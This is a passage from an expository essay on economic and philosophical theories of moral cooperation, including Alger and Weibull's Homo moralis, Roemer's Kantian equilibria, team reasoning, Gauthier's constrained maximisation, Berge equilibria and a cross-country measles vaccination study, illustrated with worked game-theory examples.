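If people met at random, rare newcomers would almost never meet each other. Matching is assortative when people meet their own type more often than its share of the population would suggest. Alger and Weibull measure this by σ, which is in effect the probability that a newcomer meets another newcomer when newcomers are rare. Between siblings, σ is 1/2, because a child with a rare trait almost certainly inherited it from only one parent, and a brother or sister has an even chance of inheriting it from the same parent.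 Between half-siblings, σ is 1/4.

The newcomers' average payoff is then

(1 − σ) × π(y, x) + σ × π(y, y),

since they meet a resident with probability 1 − σ and one another with probability σ. This is the utility of *Homo moralis* with k equal to σ. If the residents have that degree of morality, x already maximises the expression, and no newcomer can do better than they do. If the residents do something that a person with k = σ would not do, some other action pays newcomers more, and the residents lose ground.

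Suppose σ is 1/2 in the garden, so natural selection favours working an hour and a half. If residents are selfish, they work one hour and get 1.5, while newcomers who work an hour and a half average 1.625. If residents are fully Kantian, they work two hours and get 2, while the same newcomers average 2.125. If residents work an hour and a half, they get 1.875, while newcomers who work either one hour or two average only 1.75. Natural selection therefore favours less work than the efficient two hours.

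The formal result requires that *Homo moralis* have a single best reply to its own equilibrium action. The claim that other types lose also requires that, for every action, some possible type always plays it. Selection acts only on what people do, and in the prisoner's dilemma selfish people and people with k below 1/4 all defect, so selfishness survives there unless σ is above 1/4.

When matching is completely random, σ is zero and selfishness wins, as it does against Curry and Roemer's Kantians when types are hidden. Ao and Wu's *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) finds a similar effect among people who meet at random and can act through an AI agent that visibly cannot defect. Conditional cooperators adopt such agents, selfish people exploit them, and the cooperators become rarer until nobody uses the agents.

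People tend to deal with others like themselves. Alger and Weibull imagine a business school where a teacher's new ideas about ethics influence 40 students in a class of 100. If half of all business partnerships are between classmates, each of these students has about a 0.2 chance of finding a partner with the same new values. The same person may face different values of σ in different parts of life, so the theory predicts that someone can be quite moral within the family and close to selfish in an anonymous market. If people can see which group others belong to, and new values always begin within a single group, the theory predicts some morality within groups and none between them.

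### When others can see your preferences

The argument depends on preferences being hidden. If partners can see how moral someone is, they may adjust their own behaviour, so the person's preferences also affect their payoff through how partners respond. Alger and Lehmann (2023), in *Evolution of semi-Kantian preferences in two-player assortative interactions*, study this in a population of small groups whose young sometimes stay where they were born. In place of σ they use relatedness, the probability that two partners inherited their type from the same ancestor.

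When preferences are hidden, the weight on the Kantian part tends to evolve until it equals relatedness. It moves there from nearby values if one player's effort does not make the other's far more worthwhile and if behaviour has little effect on who lives next to whom. This weight applies to fitness, the expected number of descendants, which also depends on competition for places in the group. People may put a different weight on money or food.

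When preferences are visible but people cannot vary them from partner to partner, the result depends on how partners react. If my extra effort makes you want to work harder, being known as moral is an advantage, and the weight on morality tends to settle above relatedness. If it makes you want to slack off, the weight tends to settle below relatedness. Selection removes full Kantians in both cases, however closely related the partners are. They never react to what a partner does, so a slightly less moral partner can do a little less without losing any of their help.

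If people can also treat different types differently, they become full Kantians towards their own type. Towards everyone else they use the weight that would evolve among unrelated people who can see each other's preferences. In the garden that weight is zero, because one neighbour's hours never change the other's best choice. This is how Curry and Roemer assumed Kantians would behave if they could recognise Nash optimisers.

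### Morality is not altruism

An altruist puts a weight on the other player's payoff. In the garden, an altruist with a weight of 1/2 works an hour and a half, as does *Homo moralis* with k = 1/2, so we could not tell them apart from their behavior in the garden alone.

In the prisoner's dilemma, altruists and partly moral players can behave differently. An altruist who puts a weight of 1/2 on the other player's payoff values defecting against a cooperator at 5 and cooperating at 4.5, but values cooperating against a defector at 2.5 and defecting at 1.5. So when two such altruists play, one may always cooperate and get nothing while the other always defects. Two partly moral players with k = 1/2 who can randomise have only one equilibrium, in which each cooperates with probability 2/3.

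In an example that Ariel Rubinstein suggested to Alger and Weibull, two people each choose A or B. They get nothing if they choose the same letter. Otherwise the one who chose A gets 2 and the one who chose B gets 1. In a certain country everybody chooses A, so everybody gets nothing. A selfish or altruistic visitor chooses B, earning 1 and giving the host 2. A visitor who is *Homo kantiensis* chooses A half the time, because that is the best strategy if both people use it. The host then gets only 1 on average, compared with 2 from the selfish visitor.

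The players could solve the problem by flipping a public coin to decide who chooses A and who chooses B. Two full Kantians each get 3/4 on average without the coin and 3/2 with it.

### Is Kantian optimisation just a different preference?

Salonia proves that the simple Kantian equilibria of a symmetric game are exactly the Nash equilibria between two players with k = 1. In the standard dilemma, these players always cooperate. When the temptation is 8, they cooperate with probability 3/4. Players with k below 1 usually reach different outcomes, but in the standard dilemma they also always cooperate if k is at least 2/3.

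Salonia concludes that Roemer does not need a new way of optimising. In ordinary choice theory a preference is whatever a person's choices reveal, so two people who choose differently in the same situation have different preferences, and no observation could show that they want the same things but optimise differently. This seems right for predicting behaviour in symmetric games, but translating Kantian optimisation into preferences is more awkward when players differ. A multiplicative Kantian equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium between players with suitable preferences, but those preferences depend on the efforts being tested. On the lake, a fisher's preferences would have to change with each proposed pair of efforts. Roemer's description is simpler when players differ.

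Alger and Weibull deal with differences between players differently. Each person chooses a plan for every role before learning which role they will have, behind a veil of ignorance. On the lake, a full Kantian who was equally likely to be either fisher would choose efforts of 3 and 1.5, which maximise the sum of the two payoffs. These efforts are also the multiplicative equilibrium, but doubling the numbers for fisher 2's payoffs changes the plan and not the equilibrium. The veil therefore requires comparing payoffs between people, which Roemer's rule avoids.

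Salonia also gives conditions on a person's choices that hold exactly when the person maximises a weighted sum of two expected utilities. The first is ordinary expected utility, given the person's beliefs about others. The second is the expected utility of what would happen if others did the equivalent of what the person does. *Homo moralis* is the case where "the equivalent" means the same action, and other definitions lead to Roemer's multiplicative rule or to Salonia's equal sacrifices. The person's beliefs are standard, so the theory does not attribute magical thinking to them. It also leaves open what they value, so someone could both universalise and dislike inequality.

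These people differ from ordinary maximisers in satisfying only a weakened form of the independence axiom. The usual axiom implies that someone who is indifferent between two options is also indifferent between either option and a coin toss between them. But a player with k = 1/2 who is sure that the other will cooperate gets a utility of 3 from either cooperating or defecting, and 3.125 from tossing a coin. An experimenter could look for this preference for the coin toss. Salonia's weaker axiom requires independence only among actions whose universal versions are the same.

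The theorem matters for judging such people's welfare. In Salonia's game of left, middle and right, such a player goes left even when that gives a certain 0 instead of an even chance of 1. The same player also goes left when expecting the other to toss a coin between left and middle, and in that case left gives an even chance of 1 and middle a certain 0. No ranking of the outcomes alone can explain both choices. Salonia infers that we should not measure these people's welfare only by their material payoffs, as Roemer does. Someone who cares about acting rightly may not accept money as compensation for being unable to do so.

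### Taxing moral consumers

*Moral Consumers and the Environment* (Fosgerau and Weibull, 2026) applies the model to goods that cause pollution. Everyone shares the damage equally, and each consumer decides whether to buy one unit. A consumer with degree of morality k imagines that every other person would, with probability k, follow the same buying rule.

For example, suppose a unit costs 10 to make and causes damage worth 4. Buying it is efficient only if the buyer values it at more than 14. In a large population, a selfish consumer ignores their tiny share of the damage and buys the unit if they value it at more than 10. A consumer with k = 1/4 counts a quarter of the damage and buys if they value it at more than 11. Without a tax, only full Kantians would buy the right amount.

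The standard remedy is a tax equal to the damage, with the revenue divided equally among everyone. Moral consumers already hold back, but Fosgerau and Weibull show that whether this lowers the best tax depends on whether consumers know that they get the money back. Consumers who know this consider that if others bought too, there would be more damage but also more revenue to share. They therefore count k times the difference between the damage and the tax.

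| Tax | Price | Lowest value at which a consumer with k = 1/4 buys, if unaware of the refund | Lowest value if aware of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 13 | 14 | 13.25 |
| 4 | 14 | 15 | 14 |

The best tax is (1 − k) times the damage, here 3, if nobody knows about the refund, and the full 4 if everybody does. When everybody knows, they all behave like selfish consumers, because a purchase no longer does any net harm to others. No single tax is right when some people know about the refund and others don't. Fosgerau and Weibull cite surveys in Canada and Switzerland in which many residents did not know about the carbon-tax rebates they received, so they think governments should make such refunds more visible.

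Differences in morality cause a similar problem among people who do not know about the refund. With a tax of 3, a selfish consumer buys at any value above 13 and one with k = 1/2 only at values above 15. If everyone knows about it, the full tax brings all of them to 14. (These figures assume that consumers know how much damage the good does. If they know only the average for all such goods, the best tax on an unusually clean one can be negative, because uninformed moral consumers avoid it too much.)

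A cap on total emissions with tradable permits, like the European Union's Emissions Trading System, can remove the effect of morality. If the cap is binding, total emissions stay the same however many people buy. A moral consumer who understands this and imagines others following their rule concludes that this would change only the price of permits. Fosgerau and Weibull prove that under any cap at least as strict as the one that matches the full tax, there is an equilibrium in which such consumers behave selfishly as long as their k is below 1.

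### Buying and selling when quality is hidden

Morality can also help people trade. In *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries* (Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025), a seller names a price and, at the same time, a buyer sets the most they will pay. They trade if the price is no higher than that limit. Each person chooses both a price and a limit before learning which role they will have.

Selfish people can get stuck without trading even when both know that the item is worth more to the buyer than to the seller. If the seller asks too much and the buyer will pay too little, neither gains by changing alone. A person with any k above zero would change. They can set an asking price no higher than their own buying limit without being drawn into a bad trade with the other person, so they lose nothing, and they like the imagined result in which they would trade with someone like themselves.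 When k is above 0 and below 1, only equilibria with trade remain. Altruism helps less. In this situation, a seller who acts alone can bring about a trade only by selling below cost, and a buyer only by paying more than the item is worth to them. Unless that loss is small, only someone with a strong concern for the other person would accept it.

The same thing happens when buyers do not know the quality of the item, as long as good and bad items are both worth trading. If buyers expect high enough quality on average, selfish people may trade both kinds, only the bad kind, or nothing. If people are even slightly moral, only the equilibria in which they trade both kinds remain.

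A slight degree of morality is not enough to stop sellers from passing off bad items as good when bad items are not worth trading. Suppose that a good item is worth 10 to the buyer and costs the seller 6 to provide, while a bad one is worth 2 and costs 4. The price must be at least 6 for anyone to sell good items. At a price of 6, the owner of a bad item gains 2 by passing it off as good, but the buyer and seller together lose 2. Behind the veil, the moral part of the owner's utility counts that whole loss, so they refrain only if 2(1 − k) is no more than 2k, which means k must be at least 1/2. At a price of 8, they would gain 4 and k would have to be at least 2/3.

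## Team reasoning and keeping agreements: other routes to cooperation

*Homo moralis* and Roemer's Kantian optimiser both imagine other people acting as they do, but each still decides as an individual, by comparing outcomes for themselves. In team reasoning, each player asks "what should we do?", works out which combination of everyone's actions would be best for the group, and does their own part in it.

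### Left or right

In *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, the economist Robert Sugden illustrates the idea with two footballers on the same team. One must pass the ball left or right before an opponent reaches him, and the other must run left or right at the same moment to meet it. They have a 10 percent chance of scoring if both choose left, an 11 percent chance if both choose right, and no chance otherwise. Both want their team to score, so neither can gain by free riding.

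The passer and the runner should clearly both choose right, but standard game theory cannot show this. Right is best for each player only if the other also chooses right, so both choosing left is a Nash equilibrium too. In Sugden's story, a coach tells the pair to choose right, and the passer objects that this gives him no reason to do so until the runner has one. The coach is saying what the two should do together, while the passer is asking what he should do, given what he expects the runner to do.

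Game theorists call this kind of game Hi-Lo. In an experiment by Nicholas Bardsley, 54 of 56 students chose the better option in each of two such games. In *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, Gold and Colman (2018) argue that standard game theory fails to explain such choices and that team reasoning can explain them.

Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, set out the reasoning step by step:

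- I am a member of this group.
- It is common knowledge in the group that every member identifies with it, meaning that they think of it as a single agent with a single goal.
- It is common knowledge that every member wants to achieve that goal as fully as possible.
- It is common knowledge that one particular combination of actions achieves it better than any other.
- Therefore I should do my part in that combination.

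Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In Hi-Lo, team reasoners conclude that they should choose right. In the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, suppose the pair wants a high average payoff. The average is 3 if both cooperate, 2.5 if only one does and 1 if neither does, so each player should cooperate.

Giving each player the group's goal is not enough to ensure cooperation. Gold and Sugden use a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10 for defecting against a cooperator, 8 for mutual cooperation, 6 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. The average payoff is 8 if both cooperate, 6 if both defect and 5 if they differ. A player who wants the highest average but decides alone should defect if the other will defect, because 6 is more than 5. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium, and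 the game has become another Hi-Lo. The players avoid mutual defection only if they also choose as a pair.

The game theorist Ken Binmore thinks that cooperation in a true prisoner's dilemma must come from "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". He argues that if the payoffs record everything a player is trying to achieve, a player who can get 5 instead of 3 will take the 5, and someone who doesn't must have different payoffs. Gold and Sugden reply that the payoffs record what each player wants to achieve as an individual. Someone who sees the game as a problem for the pair, they say, is pursuing a different goal just as rationally. They dispute Binmore's assumption that only individuals can be agents.

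### How a team differs from a group of Kantians

Roemer's Kantian optimisers have no common goal. Each compares only their own payoffs, and only across cases where everyone takes the same action or makes the same change. A team needs a common goal, but it can consider any combination of actions, including ones that give people different jobs.

On the lake, a team that wants the largest total payoff chooses the same efforts as the multiplicative Kantians, but it has to compare one fisher's payoff with the other's. In *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, Gold (2014) points out that a team could avoid such comparisons by requiring only that its goal respect Pareto improvements. Such a team would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, but it could not rank mutual defection against the outcome where one player gets 5 and the other 0.

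Team reasoning and the Kantian rule give different recommendations when the temptation payoff rises from 5 to 8. The pair then does best if one player defects and the other cooperates, for an average of 4 each. Two combinations achieve this, and team reasoning requires a single best one, so it doesn't tell either player what to do. To choose between the two, the players would need to toss a coin that both could see. The Kantian rule still recommends cooperating with probability three-quarters.

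### When your partner may not be on the team

The steps above assume that both players think of themselves as a pair, and know this about each other. The economist Michael Bacharach, whose book on the subject was published in 2006 after his death, dropped this assumption. He thought that people see a situation through a frame, the set of concepts they use to think about it, and that they do not choose their frames. He compared the prisoner's dilemma to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. A player who notices that both do better by cooperating may see a problem "for us", while one who notices that the other could double-cross them may see a problem "for me".

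Let ω be the probability that any given player sees the game as a problem for the pair. Players who do not see it this way defect. The others choose the plan that is best for the pair on average, allowing for the chance that one or both players will not follow it. Bacharach called this circumspect team reasoning.

For example, suppose the payoffs are the standard 5, 3 and 1, except that cooperating against a defector now costs the cooperator 4, for a payoff of −4. The average payoff is 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0.5 if one cooperates. If team reasoners cooperate, both players do so with probability ω², exactly one does with probability 2ω(1 − ω), and neither does with probability (1 − ω)². The expected average is

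3ω² + 0.5 × 2ω(1 − ω) + (1 − ω)² = 1 − ω + 3ω².

If team reasoners defect, the average is certain to be 1. Cooperating is therefore better for the pair when 3ω² is larger than ω, that is, when ω is above 1/3.

| Probability that a given player reasons as a team member | Average payoff if team reasoners cooperate, with −4 for a lone cooperator | The same, with 0 for a lone cooperator |
|---|---|---|
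| 1/4 | 0.94 | 1.69 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1.89 |
| 1/2 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |

With the standard payoff of 0 for a lone cooperator, cooperating is best for the pair at any ω above zero. A player who cooperates alone loses 1 while the other gains 4, so a team reasoner cooperates even when almost certain that the other will defect.

The threshold of 1/3 comes from judging the plan as if neither player yet knew how they would see the game. But someone who is already reasoning as a team member knows that at least one player will follow the plan. If this player treats their own membership as certain, cooperation gives the pair an average of 3ω + 0.5(1 − ω), which is above 1 when ω is above 1/5. Using the theory to make predictions requires deciding which calculation people make.

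Bacharach's theory can explain why some people cooperate and others defect in the same one-shot game, and why each side finds its own choice obvious. It also implies that team members will accept heavy losses. With the payoff of −4 and ω at 1/2, a team reasoner gets −0.5 on average and a defector gets 3. Bacharach accepted this implication. According to Gold, he thought group identification could explain why members of nationalist movements sacrifice their lives, so he allowed that the group's goal might be bad for some of its members.

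The philosopher Donald Regan's cooperative utilitarianism leads to a similar self-sacrifice. Regan held that everyone should join with whoever else is cooperating to produce the best results for all people, given what non-cooperators will do. Suppose five of the ten countries in the earlier climate example did this. They would count the benefits of their cuts to all ten countries, so they would cut as much as five pure Kantians and end up worse off than if no country had cooperated. If they aimed only for the best total result for the five of them, they would act like impure Kantians, and all five would gain.

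### Cooperation for mutual advantage

Sugden's theory of team reasoning rules out such sacrifices. Gold explains that Sugden wants to describe how people cooperate for mutual advantage, so a group's goal cannot leave any member worse off than if everyone acted as an individual. Maximizing the total payoff does not meet this condition on the lake, because it leaves fisher 2 worse off than at the Nash equilibrium. A goal acceptable to both fishers would have to include some compensation for fisher 2.

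Sugden's team members also need assurance. They do their part only if they have reason to believe that the others identify with the group, accept its goal and reason in the same way. Public promises and experience can both provide this assurance. If strangers in a town usually give directions when asked, people there have evidence that others will do their part in the practice. Without such assurance, Sugden's players would not reason as a team in the game with the payoff of −4, even if ω were 1/2.

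Even with assurance, each person must still decide whether to endorse team reasoning. In Bacharach's account, a psychological process leads people to see themselves as a team and act accordingly, so they don't make this decision.

The temptation to defect is different for a team reasoner than for a Kantian. Someone who trusts a Kantian partner can still see that defecting would raise their own payoff from 3 to 5. A team reasoner sees the same defection as lowering the pair's average payoff from 3 to 2.5, and is tempted only if they return to asking "what should I do?" Gold and Sugden accept that a person may feel drawn to both this question and "what should we do?" at once. They argue that instrumental reasoning cannot decide between the two, because it has to start from an agent whose goals it serves.

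### Does the theory assume cooperation?

A sceptic may say that team reasoning assumes the cooperation it should explain, because the players already see themselves as a team, share a goal and know this about each other. Sugden's version looks especially suspect, since one of its premises is that the other players endorse and act on the same reasoning, including that premise.

Gold and Sugden answer the charge that team reasoning is circular by comparing it to an international treaty that takes effect only after a certain number of countries have ratified it. Each country commits itself when it ratifies, but the commitment has no consequences until enough others have ratified too. The treaty is not circular, even though it refers to its own ratification. Similarly, someone can endorse team reasoning before knowing whether others do, and act on it only once they are assured that others endorse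 it too.

This shows that the theory is coherent, but not why anyone would endorse it. Bacharach gives more of an explanation by proposing that people are more likely to see themselves as a group when a game has a Nash equilibrium that everyone could improve on by acting together. He expected Hi-Lo to prompt this view reliably and the prisoner's dilemma to do so less reliably, since players also notice the chance of a double-cross. This proposal can be tested, so it does more than restate that people cooperate.

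Gold and Sugden also use Hi-Lo to shift the burden of proof. Nobody doubts that choosing the better option in Hi-Lo is rational, and they think a theory of rational choice should explain why. Once team reasoning explains this, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma requires only the further assumption that mutual cooperation is best for the pair. This is a good argument that team reasoning can be rational, but it does not show that people must use it in the prisoner's dilemma, where their interests partly conflict.

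### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tries to derive cooperation from self-interest alone. He compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always makes the choice that best serves their own preferences, given what others do. A constrained maximiser does their part in a fair agreement, real or hypothetical, when they can expect others to do theirs, and otherwise behaves like a straightforward maximiser. Gauthier argues that being a constrained maximiser is often rational, because people who can recognise this disposition will cooperate with those who have it.

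Sugden regards this as a form of team reasoning in which a bargain replaces the common goal. Constrained maximisers carry out the combination of actions they would have agreed on if they could have made binding contracts. *Morals by Convention*, a thesis on Gauthier's theory, describes the bargain. Each party first claims the most they could get from cooperating, then gives up part of that claim. A party's relative concession is the part they give up, divided by the difference between their claim and what they started with. The rational agreement minimises the largest relative concession.

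Suppose the fishers on the lake start from their Nash payoffs of 16.07 and 9.52 and can give each other fish. Efficient fishing raises the total from 25.59 to 27, so they have about 1.41 to divide. Each first claims all of it, and the larger of their two concessions is smallest when each gives up half. They would then fish 3 and 1.5 units, and fisher 1 would give fisher 2 about 1.23 fish, for payoffs of about 16.8 and 10.2. Fisher 2 gains from this agreement but not from the multiplicative Kantian equilibrium.

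For Gauthier, the starting point of a bargain matters as much as the bargain itself. He imagines masters who offer to free their slaves in return for continued service. The slaves would agree, but once free they would have no reason to keep an agreement made under coercion. He therefore requires that no party start with advantages gained by making others worse off. This arguably excludes the Nash payoffs on the lake as a starting point, since each fisher's overfishing harms the other.

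### When the disposition pays

Suppose people meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, and a share r of them are constrained maximisers. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. A straightforward maximiser who meets a constrained one passes for a cooperator and exploits them with probability q, and otherwise both defect. On average, a constrained maximiser gets

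r × [3p + (1 − p)] + (1 − r) × [0 × q + (1 − q)] = 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q,

and a straightforward maximiser gets

r × [5q + (1 − q)] + (1 − r) × 1 = 1 + 4rq.

The constrained maximiser does better when 2rp > (1 + 3r)q, or equivalently when

p/q > 3/2 + 1/(2r).

If half the population are constrained maximisers, mutual recognition must be more than 2.5 times as likely as exploitation.

| Share of constrained maximisers | How many times as likely as exploitation mutual recognition must be |
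|---|---|
| 1/10 | 6.5 |
| 1/4 | 3.5 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 |
| 3/4 | 2.17 |
| Nearly everyone | 2 |

Gauthier accepts both conditions. He says that people need to be "translucent", meaning that others can tell their disposition often enough, and that the disposition is not advantageous among people who mostly lack it. His claim that it is advantageous in the real world therefore rests on informal judgements about how well people can recognise each other's dispositions and how many of them are reasonably just.

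The calculation leaves out cases where one constrained maximiser recognises another without being recognised in return. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) adds these cases of accidental exploitation. With the standard payoffs they do no harm on average, because the two players get 5 and 0 instead of 1 each. If the lone cooperator got −4 instead, the pair would together do worse than if both had defected.

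Franssen's main objection is that Gauthier's argument applies only to a single person who enters a population of people who follow fixed rules and do not choose rationally themselves. If everyone is choosing a disposition, each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. Suppose p is 0.8 and q is 0.32, so that recognition is exactly 2.5 times as likely as exploitation. The average payoffs are then:

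| | Other is constrained | Other is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff of a constrained maximiser | 2.6 | 0.68 |
| Payoff of a straightforward maximiser | 2.28 | 1 |

This is a stag hunt, in which each person does best to be constrained if everyone else is constrained, and straightforward if everyone else is straightforward. With these numbers, Gauthier has turned a game in which defection is always the better choice into one where cooperation can be an equilibrium, but this does not give rational people a reason to choose the better of the two equilibria. They would face the footballers' problem again, which Gauthier answered with a rule that players should choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone. Sugden argues that this rule is itself a principle for deciding what "we" should do, and that individual rationality cannot support it.

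Constrained maximisers, like Curry and Roemer's Kantians, depend on seeing other people's type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that firms and countries may be easier to read than individuals, because they often have to deliberate in public. It also describes the philosopher Peter Danielson's computer programs, which can read one another's code before they play. Such programs raise a puzzle about conditional cooperation. If two programs each copy the other's move, both could cooperate or both could defect, and nothing determines which. If one copies the other's move and the other does the opposite, no pair of moves is consistent with both rules.

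Danielson wrote a program that approximates constrained maximisation and cooperates with itself. He also wrote one that approximates what he calls reciprocal cooperation, which cooperates only if the other player would otherwise defect. The two programs do equally well against each other, against themselves and against unconditional defectors. But reciprocal cooperation defects against unconditional cooperators and gets a payoff of 5, while constrained maximisation gets only 3. So if dispositions are judged by their payoffs, the best one may exploit unconditional cooperators, which is hard to reconcile with Gauthier's aim of deriving morality from self-interest.

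### The moment of choice

David Hume described two neighbouring farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain by helping each other harvest, but the farmer whose corn ripens first will have no reason to return the favour the next day. His neighbour knows this and does not help, so both lose their harvests.

Suppose the first farmer is a constrained maximiser, and the neighbour can see this and therefore helps. The next day, with the corn already in the barn, the first farmer could do better by staying at home. Gauthier answers that returning the help is still rational, because an action is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is rational to have. The farmer got help only by being disposed to return it.

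MacIntosh (1989) argues in *Two Gauthiers?* that this answer is unstable. The disposition was worth having because it persuaded the neighbour to help. Once the help has arrived, the farmer's best disposition is that of a straightforward maximiser, and if it is rational to act on the best disposition, the farmer should stay at home. Gauthier therefore needs the disposition to be permanent. The farmer has good reason to want this, since a neighbour would not trust a disposition that the farmer could drop overnight. But MacIntosh points out that this makes it rational to acquire the disposition, not to act on it. Similarly, someone could have good reason to take a pill that would make them behave irrationally later.

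He sees two ways to understand the disposition. It could be a mechanism, like a strong habit or a hypnotic suggestion, that makes people cooperate even though they would prefer not to. Their cooperation is then neither fully voluntary nor rational. Or it could be a new preference for cooperating with people who share it. If this preference is worth more than 2 to a player in the standard prisoner's dilemma, they would rather cooperate with a like-minded partner than defect and get 5. Their choice is then voluntary and rational, but it is not constrained, because they now most want to cooperate. MacIntosh prefers this second reading, which brings Gauthier close to Alger and Weibull, who also treat morality as part of what people want.

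The objection seems right about a person who can reconsider freely at each moment. It has less force against a program, or an institution whose rules are hard to change, because both can commit in advance to a way of acting. For people, Gauthier's argument works best as advice about what character to develop, or to encourage in children.

Gauthier later looked for a more direct answer. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rational Deliberation*, a review of his selected writings, says that in his later essays he came to reject the orthodox view that rational people maximise. In *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013), he argues that rational people cooperate to bring about an agreed, efficient outcome instead of looking for their best reply to one another. On this view the farmer returns the favour because doing so is part of the agreed plan, and there is no need to justify the disposition first.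 But Gauthier no longer derives cooperation from the ordinary idea of rationality. He replaces that idea with another, much as team reasoning does, so someone who accepts only the ordinary idea has no reason to follow him.

### Choosing whether to be a Kantian

In a model published in *Economics and Philosophy* in 2020, people choose whether to reason as Kantians. Players who do so in the prisoner's dilemma receive a "psychic" payoff equal to the payoff for mutual cooperation, whatever the other player does. If both players reason this way, they also end up materially better off than at the Nash equilibrium.

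For example, take the standard payoffs and suppose that Kantians cooperate and always feel that they have got 3, while everyone else defects and cares only about material payoffs. It is then better to defect against a Kantian and get 5, but better to be a Kantian against a defector and feel that one has got 3 than to defect and get 1. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player reasons as a Kantian with probability 1/2, because a defector then also gets 3 on average.

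At this equilibrium, everyone is equally satisfied, but Kantians average a material payoff of only 1.5, while defectors average 3. The choice to be moral is stable if people care about the psychic payoff, but not if they copy those with the highest material payoffs. Without the psychic payoff, choosing to be a Kantian would be the same as choosing to cooperate in the original game, and nobody would do it.

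### Doing what is best for the other player

In a Berge equilibrium, each player's opponents jointly do what is best for that player, given that player's own choice. With two players, each does what is best for the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player always gets more if the other cooperates, so mutual cooperation is the only Berge equilibrium. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (Savva, Lombardi and Jain, 2026) describes this as a formal version of the Golden Rule. As in Roemer's theory, the players' payoff functions stay the same, but each player acts to raise somebody else's payoff.

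This rule does not solve Hi-Lo. If the passer goes left, the runner helps him most by going left, so both choosing left is also a Berge equilibrium. The rule can also require far too much of people when they choose how much to help. In the shared garden, each neighbour benefits from every hour the other works, however tired the other gets. If each can work at most ten hours, the only Berge equilibrium is for both to work all ten, which gives each a payoff of −30. Nash optimisers would get 1.5 each.

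According to Savva and colleagues, Ünveren and others proved in 2023 that, apart from exceptional cases, efficient Berge equilibria of symmetric games are also Kantian equilibria. The proof does not cover inefficient Berge equilibria. Both rules recommend mutual cooperation in the standard prisoner's dilemma, but when the temptation is 8, Berge players still always cooperate and get 3 each, whereas Kantians cooperate three times out of four and get 3.25 on average. Savva and colleagues conclude that observing people in social dilemmas cannot show which of the two rules they follow. This is true of the standard prisoner's dilemma, but not of the garden, where Kantians would work two hours each.

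Savva and colleagues mainly ask whether a designer of institutions could use such altruism. A planner might want a procedure, such as a voting rule, whose equilibrium outcomes are exactly the socially desirable ones, whatever preferences people have. If people can rank the possible outcomes in any order without ties, and the planner never wants an outcome when everyone prefers another, then only a dictatorship, in which one fixed person always gets their favourite outcome, works for Berge players.

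The difficulty comes from mixing messages that people would send in different circumstances. Suppose one committee member sends the message she would send if preferences were A, and all the others send the messages they would send if preferences were B. Under A, she must like the resulting outcome no better than the one the planner intended for A, because otherwise the others would have produced it for her. Under B, each of the others must like it no better than the outcome intended for B, because otherwise she would have helped to produce it for them. The procedure must satisfy all these conditions at once. Nash players create this conflict only when there are two of them, because they do not change their messages together for one member's benefit.

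Selfish players therefore leave the planner more options. With three or more Nash players, a procedure can be efficient without being a dictatorship, and a planner can achieve with Nash players anything that is achievable with Berge players. Savva and colleagues call the difference an "altruism tax". They note that Roemer reached a much more favourable result for Kantian players in 2010, showing that a procedure can bring about the proportional solution. His result concerns only people who produce and share goods, while the theorem about Berge players covers every possible ranking of any set of outcomes.

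## Vaccination and laboratory games: do people reason this way?

Vaccinating a child against measles also protects other children, because the virus spreads less easily when fewer children can catch it. Where nearly everyone is vaccinated, it can hardly spread, which is called herd immunity. Parents who worry about side effects may therefore prefer to rely on other people's children being vaccinated. If many do so, coverage falls and all unvaccinated children become more likely to catch measles.

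In *Nash versus Kant*, De Donder, Llavador, Roemer and colleagues (2024) use this dilemma to test whether parents behave more like Nash optimisers or like multiplicative Kantians. They surveyed between 1,052 and 1,210 adults aged 20 to 45 in each of the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Canada and Mexico. The share of parents who had vaccinated their child ranged from 83 percent in the United States to 97 percent in Mexico. None of the six countries enforced a legal requirement to vaccinate when the parents decided.

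In the researchers' model, a parent's payoff is 1 if the child stays healthy, 0 if measles kills or severely disables the child, and in between if the child has a side effect from the vaccine. To estimate the payoff for a side effect, the researchers asked people in a survey whether they would rather their child had a bad side effect or faced an unrelated 1 percent risk of dying, and then varied the risk. They also asked people to estimate the chance of a side effect and the chance that a child with measles would die or become severely disabled.

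Free riding is tempting given the average American answers. Parents put the chance of a side effect at 4.8 percent and its payoff at 0.85, so vaccination brings an expected loss of about 0.007. The typical answer for the chance that measles would kill or disable a child who caught it was 0.3 percent. At American coverage of about 92 percent, the researchers estimate that an unvaccinated child has a 0.045 percent chance of catching measles by the age of five. Vaccination therefore removes an expected loss of only about 0.0000014. These parents greatly overestimate the danger of the vaccine, but given their beliefs, the expected loss from vaccination is about 5,000 times the benefit to their own child.

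To account for self-interested parents who vaccinate anyway, De Donder and colleagues add a small bonus, which varies from parent to parent, for doing what doctors and society recommend. A Nash parent vaccinates if the bonus and the protection from measles together outweigh the expected side effects. A Kantian parent asks whether they would like everyone's probability of vaccinating to change by the same factor, and so also counts the protection their child would get from other people's vaccinations. The researchers prove that coverage is higher if parents are Kantian.

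They then calculated both equilibria from the survey answers and estimated how often parents would have to deviate from each by mistake to explain their choices. In all six countries, the Kantian equilibrium required significantly fewer mistakes, and the difference was largest in Mexico.

### What the vaccination data can show

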